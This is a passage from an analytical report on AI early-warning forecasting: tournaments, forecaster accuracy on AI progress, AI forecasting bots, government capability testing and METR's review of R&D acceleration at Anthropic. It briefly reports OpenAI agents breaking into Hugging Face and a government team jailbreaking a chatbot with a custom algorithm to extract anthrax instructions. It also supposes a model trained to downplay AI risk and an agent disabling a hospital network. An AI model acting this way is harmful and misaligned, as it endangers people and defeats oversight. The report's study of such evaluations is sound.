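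In total, the American platform attracted 3,433 forecasters, who made 200,901 forecasts on 409 questions, according to RAND. The ICPM had collected about as many forecasts by early 2018. The American platform's forecasters also wrote 183,752 rationales, so officials could have read the reasoning behind the forecasts.

There is much less evidence of influence. In its review of the platform's impact in 2024, RAND (2024) lists several research projects that used the forecasts. One team compared the views of the crowd and RAND's analysts on China's ability to make advanced chipmaking tools, and expected the results to "help inform proposed policy actions". Researchers on African security planned to use forecasts in published commentaries. A government client, which RAND does not name, wanted forecasts on economic crises, clashes in the South China Sea, Chinese AI and the conflict in Syria, to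 make decision-makers more aware of unlikely but serious events.

That client is evidence of demand, which the ICPM largely lacked. But RAND does not identify any decision that changed, and most of the uses it lists were still plans. Such influence is hard to trace, though, because an official may act on a RAND report on chipmaking without knowing that a crowd forecast contributed to it.

RAND has closed the platform, and the notice on the archive does not include a reason. In May 2025 RAND still hoped to make it the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy, and in its 2024 memo FAS had suggested it as one of two possible hosts for a new government forecasting programme. The archive contains the forecasters' rankings and the results of 298 scored questions. An AI warning office could use these to test its formulas for combining forecasts, or to look for people with good records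 on technology, although it would have to trace them from their usernames.

### Sixteen Czech reports

Czech Priorities, a think tank in Prague, ran Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL) with the forecasting platform Metaculus from October 2022 to March 2023. The organisers started with the people who would use the forecasts. They worked with 16 institutions, mostly Czech ministries and public agencies, and deliberately avoided foreign policy and intelligence. Czech Priorities' *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)* describes 54 questions, which an average of 72 forecasters could answer on a private site.

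Staff first met each partner several times to find out what it needed and to turn this into two to four questions. Forecasters then spent about three weeks discussing and answering them. Finally, the partner received a written report with the probabilities and the main reasons for them, followed by a meeting about how to use it. Staff sometimes drafted the emails that officials used to forward the results to colleagues.

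A handful of partners acted on their reports. One report, on foreclosures, came while the Czech government was redesigning debt relief under heavy lobbying and with too few staff. Another went to the Slovak finance ministry, which had asked for the probabilities of extreme outcomes for the European economy to check its own judgments. Czech Priorities does not say what either government did differently, so the size of the effect is unknown. Other partners said they had used the forecasts in their wider policy work, but the organisers had seen no evidence of it.

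An earlier forecast by the same think tank had a clearer effect. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, widely circulated estimates suggested that tens of thousands of refugees would reach the Czech Republic by the end of the year. Czech Priorities' forecasters expected far more, and more than 430,000 came. The think tank used the forecast to write two scenarios, of 300,000 and 500,000 arrivals, which went into a study on integrating the refugees. Several ministries used the study to plan support for housing, schools and jobs.

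This account comes from the organisers, and a think tank is keen to tell such a story. It is still the best example from any of these programmes, because the forecast was timely, it differed greatly from what others were saying, and ministries needed a number to plan with, since housing 30,000 people takes a very different programme from housing 400,000.

### Why other forecasts went unused

Most of FORPOL's difficulties had little to do with accuracy. Czech Priorities found that officials rarely acted on a forecast unless it fed into work already under way, even if it was generally useful or supported an argument they were already making. The refugee forecast met this condition because it was part of a study that ministries wanted anyway.

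Officials also did not want probabilities in only one chapter of a long policy document, because that would look inconsistent. Czech Priorities therefore advises forecasters to choose subjects that will get a separate discussion or report.

The main obstacle was keeping interested officials involved. Only about a quarter of the promising contacts saw the process through, so an office that wants ten committed users would probably need to approach forty such contacts. Officials often asked about the distant future, and nobody could score those forecasts soon enough to reward the forecasters. Sometimes the data for a good question did not exist. An official who spent weeks developing questions and got nothing she could use might also avoid forecasting afterwards.

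The names of respected experts were important when the officials who had worked on the questions passed the report to other departments, where nobody knew what a forecasting tournament was. The experts' involvement probably did little to increase those officials' own trust.

### From crowds to small groups

All three programmes moved towards using a large tournament to find a few good forecasters. Cosmic Bazaar's organisers wanted a group they could consult in a crisis. RAND selected 50 "Pro Forecasters", who consistently beat the wider crowd in 2024, and hired six of them to work directly with its analysts. Czech Priorities planned a panel of more than 30 people to answer officials' questions quickly.

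FORPOL shows why using a small group of forecasters is attractive. Its weekly active participants fell from about 160 to about 40 over six months. Forecasts that affected decisions often concerned very specific indicators, which took a lot of research and put many volunteers off. Volunteers will choose more interesting questions, but a small group can be paid or persuaded to answer the dull ones. However, none of the three programmes has published evidence that officials use a small group's forecasts more than a crowd's.

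### Who asked for the forecasts

Cosmic Bazaar was better placed within government and easier to access than the ICPM, while the RAND platform gave reasons for its forecasts and chose its questions more carefully. These changes addressed many of the complaints in the American interviews, but there is no public example of a decision that either programme changed. FORPOL differed more from the ICPM, because the institutions meant to use its forecasts helped write the questions and knew when the answers would arrive.

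This probably explains some of its success, but not necessarily all. The Czech Republic is a small country, and the think tank already knew many of its analysts and politicians. Domestic ministries also deal with quantities such as the demand for teachers, which are easier to plan around than the probability of a coup. And they can talk publicly about their successes, while an intelligence agency that used a forecast well might keep it secret.

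Other European programmes have taken the same approach. Ingber reports that citizens on Glimt, a Swedish site, answer questions from Ukrainian officials, and that some of the results go into Kyiv's analysis of public information. In Germany, the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a think tank, holds workshops where government officials choose indicators that later become questions on its platform. The information comes from Siegel, who sells forecasting software, so it is weak evidence of influence, but it suggests that more organisers now find a user before they recruit forecasters.

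FORPOL does not show whether a government would keep paying for such a service, because a fund linked to the effective altruism movement covered the costs and the tournament lasted only six months. FORPOL's staff also did much of the work a ministry would otherwise have had to do, from writing the questions to drafting the emails.

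## How well have forecasters predicted AI progress and AI harm?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress since 2022, and superforecasters have underestimated it more than AI experts have. Nobody can yet say how good either group is at forecasting AI disasters, because such events are rare and many of the forecasts run for decades.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. The 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, worked through four stages of discussion. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts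 more accurate.

Forecasters mostly could not predict AI progress and AI harm well. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* reports that the tournament's experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while its superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap.

Each group had some reason to distrust the other's forecasts. Superforecasters earned their title on geopolitical questions that closed within months, and dramatic change is rare in so short a time. The experts knew more about their subjects, but people who study the dangers of AI probably chose the field because they already thought the dangers were serious.

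Both estimates are high by the standards of emergency planning. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, 3% is nearly 40 in 100,000 a year and 0.38% is about 5 in 100,000. Mengesha and colleagues note that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year or more than two years away. Even the superforecasters' estimate is above that probability threshold, but the two-year limit would exclude most of the risk under either estimate.

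### The first 38 results

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July 2025) | 2.3% | 8.6% |
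| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still thought all four unlikely. The same unexpectedly fast progress in language models led to all four results, so they are not independent tests of the two groups.

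The experts may also have been right about AI because they expect more of new technologies in general than other people do. That would also explain why they did worse on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic but the experts were further off. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

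Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the extended trend. An AI warning office should therefore extend the current trend first, then ask its forecasters why they expect a departure from it.

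The institute also hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust. It found almost no correlation between how well people did on the 38 questions and how worried they were about extinction. The next batch of questions closes in 2030.

### The expert panel

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks people for forecasts about AI roughly every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Only 63 of the experts were computer scientists, and the rest were economists, people from industry and researchers at think tanks.

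In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts estimated a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. This happened about a year later, in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. In November a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) listed the mathematician's announcement on 21 November.

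Shorter-range forecasts of when AI would solve a Millennium Problem did much worse than the 60% forecast for 2040, which an early success does not prove wrong. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters still gave only a 5% chance that it would happen that year.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, compares other forecasts, including his own misses, with results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The table combines his figures with those from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The time horizon in the first row is the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

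| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
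| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The first row is the most striking because the best published time horizon doubled from 1.5 hours while the panel was making those forecasts, between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a revision in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so the 94% score and the earlier scores come from slightly different tests. But models had passed Todd's 32% half a year before the revision.

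Todd gives two reasons for his own errors, which probably apply to other forecasters too. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also implicitly expected equal steps of progress to add equal numbers of percentage points to a model's score. If one step doubles a score from 2% to 4%, a step of the same size may take a later model from 10% to 20%, but he had expected something more like 12%.

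According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts did better. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, as what they promised within 6 months tended to take 6 to 18. That ranking may be changing. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. The median superforecaster now expects models to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the median expert expects this by 2030.

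### Forecasts that were close, or too high

People who follow AI closely can predict some benchmark scores a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who read an AI newsletter. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, they forecast 88% and the result was 80.9%. They greatly underestimated revenue, forecasting $16 billion a year for three leading companies that reached $30.4 billion.

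These respondents also expected very powerful AI soon. Those who expected it by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later, so this expectation does not seem to explain why the group did well. As in the 2022 tournament, near-term accuracy was no guide to whose broader view of AI was right.

Some prominent forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI automating AI research and producing superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

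Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more serious objection by comparing benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google published about real research tasks inside the companies. The time horizon inferred from benchmarks is 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observed and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four to seven months, benchmarks run roughly two to three years ahead of real research work. An office that predicts benchmark scores well could therefore still warn years too early.

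### Forecasts of harm

Few forecasts about harm from AI have reached the date when they can be checked, so there is much less evidence of their accuracy. The closest examples in Epoch AI's review are questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents put the chance of an increase at 60% for cyberattack, 65% for models acting on their own, and only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised its ratings in all three categories.

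When an event given a 30% chance happens, that is only weak evidence of a bad forecast, but the respondents' reasoning was faulty. Many argued, probably correctly, that a model would struggle to devise a truly new threat. They paid too little attention to the other way a model could meet OpenAI's threshold, by helping someone with basic training make a known type of weapon. Epoch AI cites a separate study in which superforecasters and biology experts also greatly underestimated this kind of help.

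The survey's worst benchmark forecast was about hacking. Respondents expected the best model to score 62% on Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, but it scored 82%. Some had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing a high score because it would bring scrutiny. The survey's clearest errors about capabilities therefore concerned cyberattacks and biological weapons, two of the dangers that matter most to a warning office.

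Injuries and losses depend on what people do with the models, which ratings and test scores do not measure. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that most of the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's early essay *What 2026 Looks Like* held up, while most of those about politics and culture did not. The 421 respondents also misjudged public opinion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did. However, Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

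### Why good scores say little about catastrophes

Suppose the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says q. Her expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right is luck, which no forecaster can avoid. The second is the penalty for her error. If the true chance of a disaster is 3% and she says 1%, the penalty is 0.02² = 0.0004. If the true chance of an election result is 60% and she says 80%, the penalty is 0.2² = 0.04, a hundred times as large. Her place in a ranking will therefore depend almost entirely on questions like the election.

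The smaller error can matter just as much to an official, because a safeguard that is worth its cost when the risk is 3% may not be worth it when the risk is 1%.

Luck makes the problem worse. A disaster with a 3% chance of happening does not happen in 97 cases out of 100, and in those cases a forecaster who wrongly said 1% gets a better (lower) score than one who correctly said 3% (0.0001 against 0.0009). The more accurate forecaster scores better only in the other three. Both would have to answer about 1,200 unrelated questions of this kind before her expected lead was twice the typical swing from luck, and no government has that many unrelated AI catastrophes to ask about.

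Using the logarithmic score instead helps a little. This score depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, so it heavily penalises rating an event as nearly impossible if it then occurs. Under this rule, the penalty for saying 1% instead of 3% is about an eighth of the penalty for the error on the election, rather than a hundredth. But the two forecasters would still need more than 800 questions.

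Good calibration across a large sample of ordinary questions does not guarantee good calibration on the subjects that governments most need to understand. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million questions and contracts on four platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but in some highly consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low.

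### Asking where the forecasters disagree

One remedy is to score forecasters on intermediate questions about events that might come before a disaster. The results from 2022 suggest that these must be questions on which forecasters disagree. Suppose worried experts give a 40% chance that an AI agent disables a hospital network by 2028 without anyone ordering it to, and sceptics give 10%. An official who trusted both groups equally should put 80% of her trust in the worried group if this happens, since they thought it four times as likely, and 40% if it does not. A question on which both groups say 20% would not help her decide whom to believe.

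One such question in the tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%. A "yes" would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress but weaker evidence for their view of extinction risk, because a forecaster can be right about how fast a technology arrives and still be wrong about its effects.

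### If one thing happens, how likely is another?

Forecasters can use conditional questions to find the source of a disagreement. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI research becomes fully automatic by 2035, and a 6% chance of catastrophe if it does. Another puts these chances at 10% and 3.8%. These probabilities are invented, but if both forecasters see no danger without that automation, their overall estimates are 3% and 0.38%, the same as the two groups' figures for extinction. Most of their disagreement is about automation, and they will learn who was right about that by 2035.

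Conditional questions can also mislead officials who want to know whether a policy works. A government is most likely to license AI companies after a frightening accident, so forecasters may think another accident is more likely with licensing than without it, even if they believe licensing makes accidents rarer. Alexander suggests adding more conditions, such as whether an accident has already happened, until the cases being compared differ only in the policy. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, which is more than any human panel would answer, though an AI system could answer them all.

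Such answers are hard to test because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on to see what that change caused. Passing this test shows that a forecaster understands cause and effect in a game, which is only a first step towards showing that she understands them in the real world.

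### Predicting the other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring is a way to score forecasts before the outcome is known. Each forecaster predicts what another group of skilled forecasters will say, and scores well if the prediction is close. A forecaster who expects that group to look honestly for the truth does best by looking for it too. Even though nobody can pay forecasters in 2100, the method gives them a reason to think hard about what will happen by then.

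Reciprocal scoring has the weakness that it rewards errors everyone shares. A participant in 2022 who guessed that superforecasters would give AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold would have scored perfectly, even though AI systems reached gold three years later. The method also penalises anyone who sees a danger that the others have missed, and a warning office needs to hear from that person. The office could use reciprocal scoring to get careful reasoning about distant risks, but it should not silence or demote people for disagreeing with the group.

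### How good are AI forecasters?

An AI forecasting system usually consists of a general-purpose model and a program that guides the model's research. For example, the company Cassi AI built a system that breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, gets forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

In July 2026 this system led the ForecastBench tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the accuracy of this system, and of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. About six months earlier, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had extrapolated the trend and projected parity in November 2026. That projection was a few months too late, though July was well within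 its margin of error.

However, the superforecasters had last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024. The institute adjusts statistically for question difficulty to compare them with AI systems that answered different questions two years later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with old forecasts from people who have since stopped taking part. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the result, but the institute concedes the point and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. On questions with a market price, Dominus found that Cassi's system, like the superforecasters, came close to beating the price but did not reliably do so.

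Metaculus has a cleaner test, because its human forecasters and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions at about the same time. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters with strong records get three days for each question and can read each other's forecasts and comments. The bots answer in the last hour and a half without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus then compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions.

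The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' forecast to the professionals', so zero is a tie. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20, meaning that on yes-or-no questions they typically gave the true answer about 18% less probability than the professionals did. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the latest score was −0.26, far too small a gap to distinguish from luck, although the four best individual forecasters were still human.

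These live results deserve more weight than most tests on past events, because a model may have seen the outcome in its training data or may find it in a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, warns that models cannot convincingly forecast as if they had not seen an outcome, and gives this as a reason to doubt several earlier claims of parity. A government that buys a forecasting system should test it on questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

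### What a warning office would gain

The main advantages of forecasting bots are price and speed. Alexander says a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. The best bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament cost about $1.40 per question. At that price, an office could update 500 indicators daily for $700 a day. Bots could also answer the dull, specific questions that volunteers in the Czech project tended to avoid, and they could run on a classified network, where few people have clearance to take part.

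Low-cost forecasts from AI systems would not necessarily be good ones on this subject. AI systems as well as people produced the 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem, and the systems' training in ordinary forecasting may be part of the cause. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the advice that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice for a tournament in which 67% of yes-or-no questions end in "no", but poor advice for forecasting a technology whose abilities have been doubling in months. It is even worse for an early warning office, whose job is to notice when the status quo is about to end.

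AI systems were also weak at conditional questions, which would be very useful to officials. Alexander reports that when the institute tested the systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best humans at answering conditional questions.

### Many models, one opinion

Agreement among AI systems can be weak evidence that a forecast is right, because the systems may share the same errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, although three different companies had built them. Taken at face value, that figure means that averaging the three reduces random error only as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters would. Adding a hundred more models whose errors were equally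 correlated would raise this to no more than 1.3.

The true position is probably somewhat better. Even forecasters who never spoke to each other would have correlated errors, because surprising events make them all wrong together. GPT-4o is also an old model. But Metaculus's results suggest that using more bots does not help by itself. In summer 2026 a team of all 274 bots scored −12 against the professionals, far worse than the best ten.

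A shared error would be especially dangerous if the companies being monitored had made the models. If training had taught a model to play down the risks of AI, or of its maker's products, every forecast that relied on it would be biased in the same direction, and the Brier score would hardly show it, for the reasons given above. This danger is hypothetical, but an office could easily check for it by asking the model the same question several times, changing only the company's name.

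It could also keep a small panel of people who write down their forecasts before they see the AI's. The panel would have to do some of this work without AI, or its errors would soon resemble the AI's, but working without AI would make its forecasts less accurate. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an AI assistant, now long out of date, improved their accuracy by 24% to 28%.

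## What can governments measure for themselves?

Governments can test AI models for dangerous abilities before public release, as Britain has done since 2023. Finding out how fast AI is improving inside AI companies is much harder, because the companies hold the best evidence and mostly decide who may see it.

### From a test to an indicator

A capability evaluation becomes a useful indicator once testers can compare the result with human performance and with earlier models. If a model breaks into a practice network, for example, an official needs to know whether a skilled person would have taken ten minutes or ten days, and whether last year's models could have done it too.

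Britain's government testing body sorts hacking tasks by the skill they would demand of a person. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A success rate is easy to understand, but it cannot rise above 100%, so it stops being informative once models can do nearly all the tasks. The institute therefore also measures how long a task models can manage, as METR does for software:

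1. Testers collect tasks of different lengths and work out how long each would take a human expert.
2. They give a model the same tasks, with suitable tools and a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.)
3. Models usually fail more often on longer tasks, so the testers fit a curve to the results and find the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. This is its time horizon.
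4. They plot the horizons of the best models by date and calculate how quickly the figure doubles.

The AI Security Institute estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the tasks resembled those in its "narrow cyber suite". In November 2025 it estimated that the length of tasks AI models could complete at that success rate was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

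The revision matters a great deal to anyone planning a response. If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be

h = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Suppose a government fears models that can do a full working day (480 minutes) of expert hacking. Getting there from 16 minutes takes 4.9 doublings. That would take 39 months on the November estimate but only 23 on the February one, so three months of new data cut the government's time to prepare by 16 months.

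Governments can use the same formula to set a trigger. If the response takes a year to prepare and the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the horizon will grow nearly sixfold in that time. The government must therefore start when models reach about 82 minutes to be ready when they reach 480. An office that still assumed the 8-month doubling time would wait until 170 minutes and finish about five months too late.

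Even the February figure may have been too slow. In September, the AI minister told Parliament that the institute's tests showed the newest models substantially exceeding the trend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). The institute says its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. An office that uses such a curve should recalculate it with every major model, and should treat a model well above it as a significant finding in itself.

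### Testing by consent

The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources. It had tested more than 30 leading models by late 2025. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. Officials could therefore learn of a dangerous ability before the public did.

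The institute tests safeguards as well as abilities. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of its experts trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, so they attacked it with a custom algorithm. This kind of test measures something different from a time horizon, because a model may have dangerous knowledge that its safeguards keep from most users. In a November 2026 letter to the prime minister, the institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

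Companies still give the institute their models before release. The government's answer to a parliamentary question confirms that this was continuing in December (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026). But the arrangement depends on voluntary commitments. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to the AI minister to ask whether such commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee planned to ask the companies whether they should decide for themselves which models need independent testing (Business Committee, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

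The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency in the Commerce Department. It also began by relying on companies' consent. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their major models before and after release. Consent is enough for testing a finished product that a company wants to sell, but it is less reliable when a company keeps a powerful model for itself, because the testers may not know the model exists.

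### What needs no permission

A government can test open-weight models without asking anyone, because their developers publish the numbers that make up the model for anyone to download and run. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

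This gap is a useful indicator because it is the time a government has to fix vulnerable systems. When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, the company can still monitor how customers use it, block some of them or withdraw the model. Nobody can do those things once an open model has the same ability. On the latest figures, the gap is perhaps half a year, but this is an average over hacking tests and may not hold for biology or other abilities.

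Governments can also learn about laboratories that share nothing with them from public information, such as research papers, job advertisements, company accounts, chip sales and data centre construction. Analysts may learn from these sources that a laboratory is preparing to train a larger model, but they will not learn much about what the model can do.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of a leading company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, studied data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic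 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The estimate depends heavily on how one does the analysis:

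| Estimate | Speed compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| Index, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The internal models were the main thing that outsiders could not have seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that hard to believe. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers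 one of the most useful facts in the assessment. A model can help build its successor for months before the public hears of it, and the public may never hear of it.

In August Anthropic had disclosed one such model, which it planned to use only internally. It was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the benchmark index, or about a month's progress. But Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it did much better than an earlier model on a test of whether AI could replace Anthropic's own researchers. An office worried about automated research would therefore do better to follow that test than the benchmark index.

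Estimating how much of the acceleration comes from AI is harder. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI now accounted for about 80% of it. One researcher said that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is weak evidence about the company's progress, because staff who set up an experiment in minutes may still wait days for a training run, and most experiments fail.

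*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is perhaps the most important finding for a government, and one of the hardest to check.

### A threshold of two

Anthropic had already agreed to a trigger for this danger. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company's safety policy sets the threshold at observed or expected progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause of the increase.

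In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Brinsa reports that the company's central estimate there was a speedup factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

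In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. Unlike Anthropic, however, METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This was the second such dispute in six months. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey.

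Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, nearly three months after the public report said "not yet", the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current ones.

Blaming the whole delay on evasiveness would be unfair, because the measurements could not settle whether progress had doubled in speed. The confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8 times, has two near its middle. The answer also depends on how the trigger is worded. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, as METR thinks possible, the current speed would be less than twice a more typical rate. If AI causes 80% of a doubling, AI alone has raised the speed to about 1.8 times the earlier rate,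 which may or may not meet the trigger.

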